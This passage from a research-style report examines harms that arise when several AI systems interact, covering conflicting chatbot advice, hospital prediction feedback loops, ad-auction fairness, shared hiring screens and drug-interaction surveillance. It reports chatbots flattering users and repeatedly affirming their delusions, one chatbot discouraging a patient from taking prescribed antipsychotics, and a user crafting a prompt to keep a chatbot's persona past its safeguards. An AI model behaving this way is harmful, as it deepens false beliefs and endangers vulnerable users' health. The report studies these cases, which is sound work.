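Some conflicts come from chance variation within one system. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026) gave several chatbots identical descriptions of symptoms and received different remedies. The same chatbot could also change its recommendation when they repeated the question. Whether a reply included a medical disclaimer seemed to depend more on the chatbot than on how serious the complaint was. Homeopathy is a poor test of accuracy, but the result shows why one reply from each of two assistants cannot establish that the assistants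 differ.

Conflicting advice can also change how people trust or use a system. Song and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people felt overwhelmed or confused when several agents gave them different information. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants judged the sentiment of texts with an AI model's recommendation, and some also saw a second opinion from another person. The second opinions changed how much participants relied on the AI and affected some aspects of their performance. Another experiment used the same 20 tasks but told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. Because the opinions still came from people, this experiment tested how participants responded to the label. It cannot show how often a real second AI would correct the first or introduce a new mistake.

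No experiment appears to have measured how conflicts between separate AI products affect trust over weeks. The diary study by Pyo and colleagues suggests that some users welcome disagreement and seek it out, but those users were experienced and were checking ordinary work.

A person who wants approval can ask one assistant after another until one says yes. If each of five assistants has a 20% chance of endorsing a particular false claim and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will endorse it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Correlated errors would make this less likely, so the independence that helps a careful checker also helps someone seeking approval.

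### Second chatbots in delusional spirals

Journalists and support groups use the term "delusional spiral" for cases where someone develops or deepens a false belief over long conversations with a chatbot that keeps affirming it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement. The researchers selected people who had already come to harm, so this figure doesn't measure how common such spirals are.

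The best-known case of one chatbot correcting another involves Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about pi and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article, the conversations lasted 300 hours over 21 days. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time it assured him that it was.

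Brooks then put the claims to Google's Gemini. Its reply, quoted in Futurism, described his story as a demonstration of how a language model can produce convincing but false narratives. He went back to ChatGPT with this and eventually got it to concede that none of it was real.

The case shows that a second chatbot can contradict a false belief after dozens of appeals to the first have failed, but Gemini may not have made the difference alone. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that Brooks was already losing confidence because the authorities he had warned did not respond. According to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025), he also opened a fresh chat and put precise, technical questions to Gemini. Because he changed the chatbot, the conversation and his questions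 at the same time, the case doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Gemini may have helped Brooks more because the conversation was new than because of which model it was. 404 Media reports on *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, a study in which researchers simulated a delusional user over 116 turns. Gemini was among the riskiest models tested, along with GPT-4o and Grok, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest. These may not be the versions people use today, but the ranking makes it unlikely that Gemini helped Brooks simply because it was generally safer.

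Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found that models that affirmed a simulated user's delusional claims in conversation correctly criticised the same claims when given them in isolation. A model told to be honest offered some criticism but went back to affirming the user within a few turns. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier replies cause it to revert, but this is untested, and most of the experiments used one model.

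A second chatbot loses this advantage if the person brings the old conversation along. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and gave these histories to newer chatbots. The chatbots still showed behaviour typical of the spirals. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted it into several other conversations. The participant could also have pasted it into another company's chatbot.

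People may also reject the system that disagrees with them. AFP's *'I applied to be pope'* describes Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Canada who believed he had unified physics and spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5, Millar found a way to switch back to GPT-4. About a month after his wife left him, he began to question his beliefs, around the time he read a news article about another Canadian's similar experience. Because he avoided GPT-5, we can't tell from his case whether it would have helped.

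Another man in the AFP article did use several AI products. Dennis Biesma, a Dutch author, generated images, videos and songs featuring a character from his novel to sell the book. He also had ChatGPT play the character. He came to regard the chatbot as a digital girlfriend and later attempted suicide. The images and songs may have made the character feel more real, but the article doesn't report that they did.

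These stories reached the public through journalists and support groups. The news is unlikely to cover people whose second chatbot corrected them after a day, or people whose chatbots both agreed with them and who never recovered. The cases therefore help identify what can happen, but not which outcome is more common.

### Clinical case reports

No published case report appears to trace a patient's delusions to several chatbots used in the same period. The closest is *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), which describes a British man in his thirties who developed mania after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT affirmed his belief in a spiritual awakening, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. He refused it and said the chatbot's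 advice had influenced him.

After a period of recovery, the patient wrote that he had given the same prompt to a different language model, which advised him to speak to a doctor or another health professional. This shows that two systems can give opposite responses to the same words. But he gave the second model only a single prompt, and it might also have drifted in an exchange as long and personal as his original one. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

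One hospital restricted a patient's use of AI chatbots, but staff recorded the restriction as "no ChatGPT". A patient can switch to another product if the plan names only one, so clinicians should list every chatbot the patient uses.

Two other reports show how little clinicians usually record. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. After he began treatment, a few hours of gaming and social media grew into evenings alone with an AI chatbot. A recommender may have supplied some of the media and the chatbot may have reinforced the beliefs, but we cannot separate these effects from the course of his illness using the sequence alone. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old who slept very little because he worked long hours with AI,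 and who also used cannabis and anabolic steroids. They refer to "AI modalities" without naming the products, so readers cannot tell whether he used one system or several.

### Choosing and testing a second assistant

A second assistant is most likely to protect someone when it is at least as accurate as the first, has not seen the earlier conversation, and answers before seeing the first one's answer. The person must also be willing to act if the two disagree. A second assistant is more likely to add harm when the person treats agreement as proof, keeps asking until some system approves, or has given every system the same account.

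The example user could ask for a second opinion on the sleep coach's advice to spend even less time in bed. Companion A is a poor choice because it holds two years of personal conversations. Companion B has less history, but neither supplier discloses its model, so the two may share errors. The general assistant has no role in the late-night chats, but the employer supplies it and may be able to see what the user writes. A better check is a new conversation with an accurate assistant that has its memory switched off. The user would say only that an adult sleeps four and a half hours a night, has fallen asleep while driving, and uses an app that keeps shortening their time in bed, then ask what that person ought to do, without mentioning what the coach or either companion has said.

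A tester can catch an assistant that simply says yes by also asking the opposite question. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a tester can detect this without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' general tendency to say yes, the method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers.

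A tester who has questions with known answers can measure much more.

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Shared errors | Give both assistants the same questions and count how often both are wrong |
| Chance variation | Repeat each question in several new chats with the same assistant |
| Loss of independence | Give the second assistant the question alone, then with the first one's answer, then with the whole earlier conversation |
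| Effect on the person's decisions | Count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong |
| False confidence | Compare how sure people are after two assistants agree with how often the agreed answer is right |
| Effort | Record the extra time spent and the conflicts left unresolved |

About 400 questions would be enough to detect a moderate correlation between the errors of two assistants that are each wrong 20% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong on 8.8% of questions, with a margin of error of about 3 points, which excludes the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The questions should resemble those that users bring, because assistants whose errors are independent on arithmetic may still tend to fail together when users ask how brilliant they are.

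The trial of people needs a group that uses one assistant, a group that asks the same assistant each question twice, and a group that uses two assistants. Without the repeat group, a benefit from thinking about the question again could look like a benefit from the second product. To test whether the pressure that Song and colleagues observed extends to separate products, researchers could deliver the same arguments through different apps on different days, without a host announcing that the apps agree. For companions and beliefs about oneself, the trial should run for weeks and record whether people stop consulting the system that contradicts them.

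## When several systems judge or treat the same person

A person can ignore a chatbot's advice, but not a rejected loan application or a pump that has already changed a drug dose. Systems that decide about people or control their treatment can therefore interact without the person choosing anything. Researchers have studied combinations of these systems more formally than combinations of assistants or companions, but most of the evidence comes from simulations and mathematics.

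### How a successful alert changes the records

Many hospitals use models that predict which patients are likely to deteriorate. Developers train these models on old records to link patterns in blood tests, heart rate and other measurements to later deaths. The model alerts staff when a new patient shows one of those patterns. If the alert leads to treatment that saves the patient, the hospital's records show the dangerous pattern followed by survival. Any model later trained on those records will link the pattern less strongly to death.

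Suppose 1,000 patients share one such pattern and 300 of them would die under usual care. The model estimates their risk at 30% and alerts staff, who prevent half of the deaths. The records now contain 150 deaths, so a version retrained on these records estimates the risk at 15%. If the hospital has set the model to send alerts only for risks above 20%, the new version sends none for the next 1,000 patients with this pattern. These patients are as ill as the first group, so without the extra care about 300 of them die.

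One model can make patient records misleading for training another. If a kidney model helps staff prevent kidney failure, some patients who would have died of it survive. A team that later builds a mortality model from the same records will find patients who had the warning signs and survived, and may not know that the kidney model's alerts were part of the reason.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the hypothetical example of a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. A model estimates the patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a chance below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After five years of such refusals, the retrained model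 estimates the chance of survival for similar patients at 0%. Lending could produce a similar loop across companies. Someone refused a loan because of one lender's model may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, and a second lender's model then gives them a worse score because of the extra debt.

### The intensive-care simulations

The main study of these effects is *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital and five facilities in New York. They simulated the use of a model by altering outcomes in these old records as if staff had acted on its predictions. The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, appeared in 2023.

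The researchers set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the outcome. They then measured its specificity, the share of patients who would not have the outcome for whom it raised no alert.

In the first simulation, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a mortality model on one period, simulated its use in the next and retrained it. Even when only 5% of the correct alerts prevented a death, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. False alarms therefore rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive.

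In the second, staff used a kidney model first, and developers then built a mortality model from the resulting records. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours after a kidney injury. The kidney model's alerts prevented 18 of those deaths at the lowest setting and 185 when half of its correct alerts worked.

In the third, staff used both models at once and acted on their predictions in random order. Once they acted on one prediction, the simulation marked the patient's other prediction invalid, because treatment had changed the patient's condition. "Effective accuracy" is the share of all predictions that were valid and correct.

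| Simulation | Measure | Without use | With use | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality model, retrained once | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 | 39% |
| Mortality model, average over all retrainings | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.41 | 20% to 31% |
| New mortality model, built after the kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.54 | 8% to 15% |
| Both at once: kidney model | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.33 | Up to 25% |
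| Both at once: mortality model | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.35 | Up to 28% |

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the journal version's ranges of 9% to 39% for one retraining, 8% to 15% for the new model and 1% to 28% for the two at once. Simultaneous models interfered with each other only slightly when staff seldom followed the predictions. When staff acted on 75% of alerts instead of 10%, invalid predictions rose about fiftyfold, from 259 to 12,803.

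The retrained model tended to underestimate risk, as in the simple example above, but the mortality model built after the kidney model tended to overestimate it.

Parts of the method may exaggerate the losses. Vaid and colleagues left the altered outcomes in place when they scored the retrained models, so an alert for a patient whom staff saved may count as a false alarm. The first two simulations also included some neglect, and in the retraining runs, 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe died because staff relied on it. Catching 90% of deaths then requires alerts for patients who look healthy, which increases false alarms. However, the researchers report that retraining did damage even with little or no neglect. The third simulation counted a prediction as useless if treatment had overtaken it, even if the prediction would have proved right.

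The scoring problem can be large. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated effective treatment in response to a hospital model's alerts. The model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although its predictions were as good as before. Their correction adds back the outcomes that the alerts prevented:

true precision = observed precision + prevented outcomes ÷ alerts

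Precision here is the share of alerts that would be followed by the outcome if nobody responded to them. If 20 patients die after 100 alerts and the alerts prevented 10 other deaths, the observed precision is 20% and the true precision is 30%. The number of prevented deaths must be calculated from a separate estimate of how well the treatment works. A second model makes true precision harder to estimate. When Ansari and colleagues added another influence on treatment, such as a second model or a new lab test, the first model's observed precision was wrong even when its own alerts had not increased treatment.

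Vaid and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the training data. One gave the new model data on which patients had received care because of an earlier prediction, and the other removed those patients. Neither fully restored performance. For models in use at the same time, they recommend recalculating every prediction after each change in a patient's treatment. If a hospital calculated predictions in batches every few hours, staff would act on some that no longer apply.

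### What hospitals have found since

No one appears to have measured every step from one model's alert to another model's mistake in a real deployment, but several deployments have provided evidence on some of the steps.

Alerts from one model seem to change the data that other models use. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a system that records each use of a medical model and what followed. In an intensive-care unit in Bern, alerts clustered in the first hour after admission, and more laboratory tests came after them. Any other model that reads laboratory results would then have more data on those patients. However, patients who trigger alerts are probably sicker and might have had more tests anyway.

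Scotland has faced the retraining problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors have been able to see version 3 scores since about 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018 covering about 4.8 million people. If doctors had used version 3 to keep some high-risk patients out of hospital, version 4 would underestimate the risk for similar patients. The researchers could not measure this effect because version 3 was available throughout Scotland, so they could not observe care without it.

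They proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. A patient who scores 30% on version 3 and 15% on version 4 would appear as 30%. This reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. The approach would become less attractive with each update, because taking the highest of five or six scores raises everyone's apparent risk, and the oldest versions reflect medical care from many years ago.

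Results for a sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals are somewhat reassuring. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. All four had used alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before tuning the second version on their own past records. The second version scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version.

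Tuning a model at a hospital that has already used alerts therefore does not necessarily ruin the model. But this comparison did not directly test the effect that Vaid and colleagues simulated, because the second version also used a different method and corrected known faults in the first. The paper also does not say whether the tuning records came from the years when the first version was in use. Sepsis was about as common after the switch as before. If alerts mainly lead to earlier treatment and seldom prevent sepsis, they rarely change the recorded outcome and do little harm to the training data.

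A hospital could measure the effect properly by hiding a model's scores for a random group of patients, whose records would show what happens without the scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares this to a clinical trial and notes that these patients lose any benefit of the scores. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) concludes that making the group somewhat larger than the ideal is generally a less serious mistake than making it too small.

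How hard it is to justify hiding a model's scores depends on the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) contrasts SPARRA, which predicts events over a year, with the Epic Sepsis Model, whose scores may lead to life-saving treatment within 15 minutes. Hiding a SPARRA score for a while is much easier to justify. A hospital with two models would need four groups, as in the sleep trial, because hiding only one model's scores would still leave the other's effects in every patient's record.

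### Fair decisions that become unfair together

Systems can also interact by competing for the same person. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed that classifiers that each meet a standard called individual fairness can violate it when they operate together. Under this standard, a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. Violations can arise this way in online advertising.

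Suppose an employer and a grocery delivery service both want to advertise to people who are equally qualified for a job. The employer bids for half of them, chosen at random. The grocery service bids for 80% of the parents and 20% of everyone else, which is reasonable for its purpose because parents are more likely to want deliveries. There is space for only one advert, and the grocery service outbids the employer whenever both bid.

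A parent sees the job advert only if the employer bids and the grocery service does not, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. For everyone else, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Parents are a quarter as likely to see a job that they are equally qualified to do, although the employer treats them the same as everyone else. If the website instead tossed a coin whenever both advertisers bid, the probabilities would be 30% and 45%, a smaller gap. Dwork and Ilvento found that their results also hold for other ways of choosing between competing tasks, and in settings other than auctions.

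An auditor who examined each advertiser's bids would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to compare the adverts that equally qualified people were shown.

One way to correct this unfairness, known as multiple-task fairness, is to require the final outcome to be fair for every task separately. According to *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020), no method of allocating adverts can guarantee this and also serve users well, because some users attract more competition than others. Enforcing the rule can leave every user worse off. In the job example, the website could satisfy it by showing the advert to only 10% of users, whether or not they are parents, which would be equal but would help no parent. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) objects that an advertiser can also get around the rule by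 posing as several advertisers.

The alternative in both papers, compositional fairness, lets users choose a few categories that matter to them, such as jobs, and requires the mix of adverts within each category to be fair. A parent who wants work could then ask for job adverts, but someone who doesn't know these adverts are missing may never ask.

### Rejected by every system

Screening systems may harm someone by agreeing too often. Suppose the example user applies to three employers, and each employer's screening system rejects 20% of applicants. The chance that all three reject the user is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if the systems decide independently, but 20% if they are identical.

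The middle row of the table shows a case between these extremes. All three screens share a component that rejects the same 100 people, and each screen then independently rejects an average of 100 more from the remaining 900.

| Screens | No rejections | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 512 | 384 | 96 | 8 |
| Partly shared | 632 | 237 | 30 | 101 |
| Identical | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

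Each row contains 600 rejections, 200 from each employer, so an auditor who checked one screen at a time could not tell the rows apart. In an ecosystem-level analysis, the auditor follows each person across all the systems and counts those whom every system fails. Eight such people would be expected if the screens were independent. The count is about 13 times that for the partly shared screens and 25 times for the identical ones.

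Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenisation and suggest that shared components cause it. In their tests on algorithmic fairness datasets, models that shared training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. A check that compares only group averages, such as those for men and women, could therefore miss much of the harm.

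Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, and how developers adapted the model made a large difference. Two employers whose screening systems use the same foundation model may therefore reject quite different people. As with correlated errors in chatbots' advice, an auditor has to compare the systems' decisions, because a list of suppliers won't show whether the systems reject the same people.

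Independence is also not always a fair standard. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants lack a licence that the job requires, three careful recruiters would all reject them too. It is more useful to count the people who should have been accepted but whom every screen rejected. This is easy on a test set with known answers but hard in hiring, because employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

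A better screen can make this kind of exclusion worse if all the employers share it. Suppose that three employers use separate screens that each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and that all three then switch to a shared screen that wrongly rejects only 10%. Each employer now makes fewer mistakes, but if the original screens made independent mistakes, the share of qualified applicants whom all three reject rises from 0.8% to 10%. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe how a shared algorithm can lock particular applicants out of a market in this way. They also show that relying on one algorithm can carry risks even when no unexpected change in conditions makes it fail.

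Applicants who must pass several screens can benefit when the screens agree. Someone looking for work needs only one offer, but a tenant may have to pass a credit check, a fraud check and the landlord's own screen to rent a flat. If each check rejects 20% of applicants, 800 in 1,000 pass all three when the checks reject the same people, but only 512 do when the checks are independent.

### When machines control treatment together

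A closed-loop controller repeatedly measures something in the body, compares it with a target, and adjusts a drug or device without waiting for a doctor. Two controllers that work well separately can disturb each other if both act on the same measurement.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 20 mm Hg below its target. One controller can give fluid and the other a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Every few minutes, each measures the pressure and corrects a fixed share of the error, as though it were the only one acting. If the shares are a and b, then:

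next error = (1 − a − b) × current error

The error shrinks over time only if a + b is between 0 and 2. The table gives the error after each of the first three corrections, with a minus sign for pressure below the target.

| Share that each corrects | One controller alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −8, −3, −1 | +4, −1, 0 |
| 100% | 0, 0, 0 | +20, −20, +20 |
| 120% | +4, −1, 0 | +28, −39, +55 |

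Each controller would pass at all three settings if tested alone. At 60%, the pair reaches the target faster than either controller would alone. At 100%, the pressure keeps swinging from 20 below the target to 20 above it, and at 120% the swings grow. Real treatments have dose limits that would stop the growth, but they also take time to work, which usually makes swings harder to control.

A designer responsible for both controllers can prevent this by dividing the correction between them or letting only one act at a time. Anaesthesia suits such planning because patients often need several drugs at once. Propofol keeps the patient unconscious, remifentanil controls pain, and rocuronium relaxes the muscles. Remifentanil also reduces how much propofol the patient needs, so separate pumps for the two drugs would keep disturbing each other. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System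 for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) compared anaesthesiologists with an automated system that controls all three drugs.

Designing three controllers as one system has several advantages over buying them from different companies. The system can account for every dose it has given, and its designers can decide in advance which goal comes first when two conflict. Engineers can test the combined system on a simulated patient, much as EyePhy's designers did with health apps. An anaesthetist can watch the patient during surgery and take over. A single manufacturer answers to regulators for how the parts work together.

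The example user's sleep coach is also a kind of controller, but it has no information about the late chats with companion A, and the companion has none about the planned bedtime. Their suppliers never agreed that sleep should take priority at one in the morning, and nobody who could step in is watching. The phone could add a little coordination by sending the coach a record of when the user has been on it at night.

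## Detecting harmful combinations after release

Trials before release rarely include enough people who use a particular pair of products. Suppose the sleep coach's supplier runs a trial with 3,000 volunteers, 5% of whom also have a companion app. If the pair causes a serious accident for one in every 1,000 people who use both, the trial has only a 14% chance of recording at least one. Once a million people use the coach, 50,000 of them also have a companion app, and the pair causes about 50 serious accidents. Someone could then find the problem, but only by collecting the cases and noticing that the people involved used both products.

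Drug trials have the same weakness. They typically involve a few thousand patients and exclude more vulnerable groups, the researcher You Chen explains in VUMC News' *Study uses AI to cast light on harmful drug-drug interactions* (2024). Chen's team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched 160,321 scientific articles, identified 111 interactions with severe effects, and checked them against the records of more than 3.4 million patients. They confirmed nine that had never been listed in DrugBank, a reference database of over 1.3 million interactions. Finding a harmful pair therefore does not guarantee that a warning reaches the people who need it.

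### What a spontaneous report contains

A spontaneous report is a voluntary account of a suspected side effect, which a doctor, patient or manufacturer sends to a monitoring centre. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden pools reports from many countries for the World Health Organization, and had collected 3.8 million by 2006. According to *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (Norén, Sundberg and colleagues, 2007), each report names the reaction and at least one suspected drug. It can also list the patient's other drugs, the doses, each drug's start and stop dates, and the date of the reaction.

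Reporters can mark two drugs as interacting, but many list them as separate suspects or blame only one. Norén and colleagues therefore count every report that lists both drugs and the reaction, whatever the reporter suspected. They can do this because the form lets reporters list drugs they don't suspect.

Reports cannot show how common a reaction is, because they omit patients who took the drug without harm and many reactions go unreported. Researchers use the reports to find signals, which they then have to test in other data.

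### Disproportionality for one drug

Without a count of patients, analysts compare reports with other reports. If a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug, they call the reporting disproportionate. *The toxicity profile and temporal dynamics of dual PD-1/CTLA-4 immune checkpoint blockade* gives the formula for a common measure, the reporting odds ratio, which is equivalent to:

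reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

Here a is the number of reports that list both the drug and the reaction, and b is the number that list the drug with other reactions. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. A signal usually requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1.

*Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* applies this method to US reports from 2004 to 2024. Of 48,391 reports with the statin atorvastatin as the main suspect, 5,236 concerned high blood sugar or diabetes, so the odds were 5,236 ÷ 43,155, or about 0.12. The odds for other drugs were about 0.02, and the ratio was 6.11. That ratio does not mean that atorvastatin makes high blood sugar six times as likely. Doctors who have heard of the link may report it more often, and a drug with few other side effects will have a higher ratio because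 b is small. Pravastatin, another statin, had a ratio of 0.75 and no signal.

### Disproportionality for a pair

Checking whether a pair is harmful in combination requires four groups of reports, much like the four arms of a factorial trial. The next table uses Norén and colleagues' counts for cerivastatin, a statin, and gemfibrozil, which also lowers blood fats. The reaction studied is rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. Doctors already knew that the pair was dangerous, so it is a good test of the method.

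| Drugs listed | All reports | With rhabdomyolysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | About 3.2 million | 3,079 | 0.1% |
| Gemfibrozil only | 5,325 | 220 | 4.1% |
| Cerivastatin only | 7,750 | 1,938 | 25.0% |
| Both | 1,431 | 1,084 | 75.8% |

The expected count comes from the first three rows. For each row, the analyst divides the reports with the reaction by the reports without it. Reports of other reactions stand in for the missing number of patients. The analyst then adds the two drugs' odds and subtracts the background once, because it is part of both:

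expected odds = odds with gemfibrozil only + odds with cerivastatin only − odds with neither

This gives 0.043 + 0.334 − 0.001 = 0.376. The analyst divides these odds by one plus the odds to get a share, 27.3%. At that rate, about 391 of the 1,431 reports that list both drugs would include rhabdomyolysis. The database has 1,084 such cases, 2.8 times as many. If either drug alone has lower odds than the background, the method uses the background odds instead, so that neither drug appears to cancel the other's risk.

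This is an additive baseline. Multiplying the drugs' odds relative to the background would predict rhabdomyolysis in about 94% of the reports, so a combination known to be dangerous would look protective.

Norén and colleagues express the comparison as a score called Omega:

Ω = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))

A score of 0 means the observed count matches the expected one, and each extra point means roughly twice as many reports. Adding 0.5 to both counts stops tiny counts from producing huge scores. With one report and an expected count of 0.01, the raw ratio is 100, but Omega is only about 1.6. The researchers chose 0.5 because, in the WHO data, it was just enough to keep series of fewer than three reports from triggering a signal.

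Suppose a register of AI harms has 12 reports of dangerous sleep loss that list both the sleep coach and companion A, and the baseline predicts 3. Omega is log₂(12.5 ÷ 3.5), or about 1.84. *Subset Analysis for Screening Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Using Pharmacovigilance Database* gives a shortcut for the lower end of the 95% interval:

lower bound = Ω − 1.96 ÷ (ln 2 × √observed)

Here the lower bound is 1.84 − 0.82, or about 1.0. The exact method that Norén and colleagues describe gives about 0.9. Both are above 0, the usual threshold, so the pair counts as a signal.

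When Norén and colleagues screened the whole WHO database, 14,927 combinations of two drugs and a reaction still passed the threshold. Some had no obvious pharmacological explanation, and experts would have to review them before anyone warned patients.

### Paroxetine and pravastatin

Much work remains after a computer flags a pair of drugs, as one famous signal shows. In *Detecting Drug Interactions From Adverse-Event Reports*, Tatonetti, Denny and colleagues (2011) searched US reports for drug pairs whose side effects resembled those of drugs known to affect blood sugar. Pravastatin and the antidepressant paroxetine stood out together, although neither did alone.

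They then looked at health records from three sites. Blood glucose rose by an average of 19 mg/dl in patients who took both drugs, and by 48 mg/dl in those with diabetes. This was much better evidence than the reports because the measurements did not depend on anyone suspecting an interaction. But doctors do not order glucose tests at random, and a patient's diet or illness can change at the same time as their medicines.

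Animal and cell experiments suggested a mechanism. Giving both drugs to diabetic rats disturbed their control of blood sugar, apparently because the combination increased their exposure to paroxetine. In cultured cells, paroxetine reduced insulin release.

Later studies of patients did not find the same harm. Researchers at a Californian medical group compared 65 patients on the pair with 2,084 on other combinations of a statin and a similar antidepressant. After adjusting for diabetes, age, sex and weight, they found no significant difference in any of three glucose measures. But with only 65 patients on the pair, the study could have missed a modest effect.

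A much larger study used two US insurance databases with more than 700,000 new users of either drug. Compared with people on pravastatin alone, those who also took paroxetine had 1.05 times the risk of type 2 diabetes in one database and 0.94 times in the other. Compared with people on paroxetine alone, those on both drugs had 1.03 and 1.02 times the risk. The study is listed as *Type II Diabetes Mellitus in Patients Exposed to Pravastatin and Paroxetine* on the register of GSK, which developed paroxetine and so had a commercial interest in the answer. Follow-up was short, and a small rise in glucose may not lead to a diagnosis of diabetes. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that the pair causes more diabetes, but a smaller or temporary effect on glucose remains possible.

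The original finding still circulates. *Statins and Antidepressants* (2022) warns that the pair may raise glucose, while *The Anti-Depressant Effects of Statins in Patients With Major Depression Post-Myocardial Infarction* (2022) reports that pravastatin is safe with all antidepressants in paroxetine's class, based on how the body breaks the drugs down. An AI register should publish the outcome of each investigation beside the signal, or people may keep avoiding a harmless pair for years.

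### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts with people who suffered a harm and compares their earlier exposures with those of similar people who did not. It works well for rare harms, because researchers do not have to follow thousands of people and wait for a few to fall ill. Prescription records also let researchers link a drug to a harm even if no doctor suspected the drug.

Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2003), in *Drug-Drug Interactions Among Elderly Patients Hospitalized for Drug Toxicity*, used seven years of records from Ontario. In each comparison, all the patients were already taking one drug. The researchers tested whether those admitted to hospital with signs of that drug's toxicity were more likely than the others to have received a second drug in the previous week.

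| Drug everyone took | Reason for admission | Second drug | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glyburide, for diabetes | Low blood sugar | Co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic | 6.6 (4.5–9.7) |
| Digoxin, for the heart | Digoxin toxicity | Clarithromycin, an antibiotic | 11.7 (7.5–18.2) |
| ACE inhibitor | High potassium | Potassium-sparing diuretic | 20.3 (13.4–30.7) |

An infection can itself upset blood sugar, so the infection might have been the cause rather than the antibiotic. To check this, the researchers repeated each comparison with a drug that had a similar use but no known interaction, such as amoxicillin in place of co-trimoxazole. None of these drugs raised the risk. The odds ratios may still include harm that the second drug would cause without the first. Potassium-sparing diuretics, for example, can raise potassium on their own.

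Known interactions do not always produce such large effects. Swart, Bianchi and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of hospitalization from drug-drug interactions in the Elderly*, examined ten common drug pairs among people aged 65 or over in the Bologna area. Only two were associated with more admissions for related conditions. One was a glucocorticoid, a type of steroid, taken with an ACE inhibitor or diuretic. The odds ratio was 2.36 for patients who had received the pair in the past month and 1.36 for those who had received it earlier. The lower ratio is consistent with a real effect that fades, but the remaining excess may mean that doctors prescribe this pair to sicker people.

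### Algorithmovigilance in hospitals

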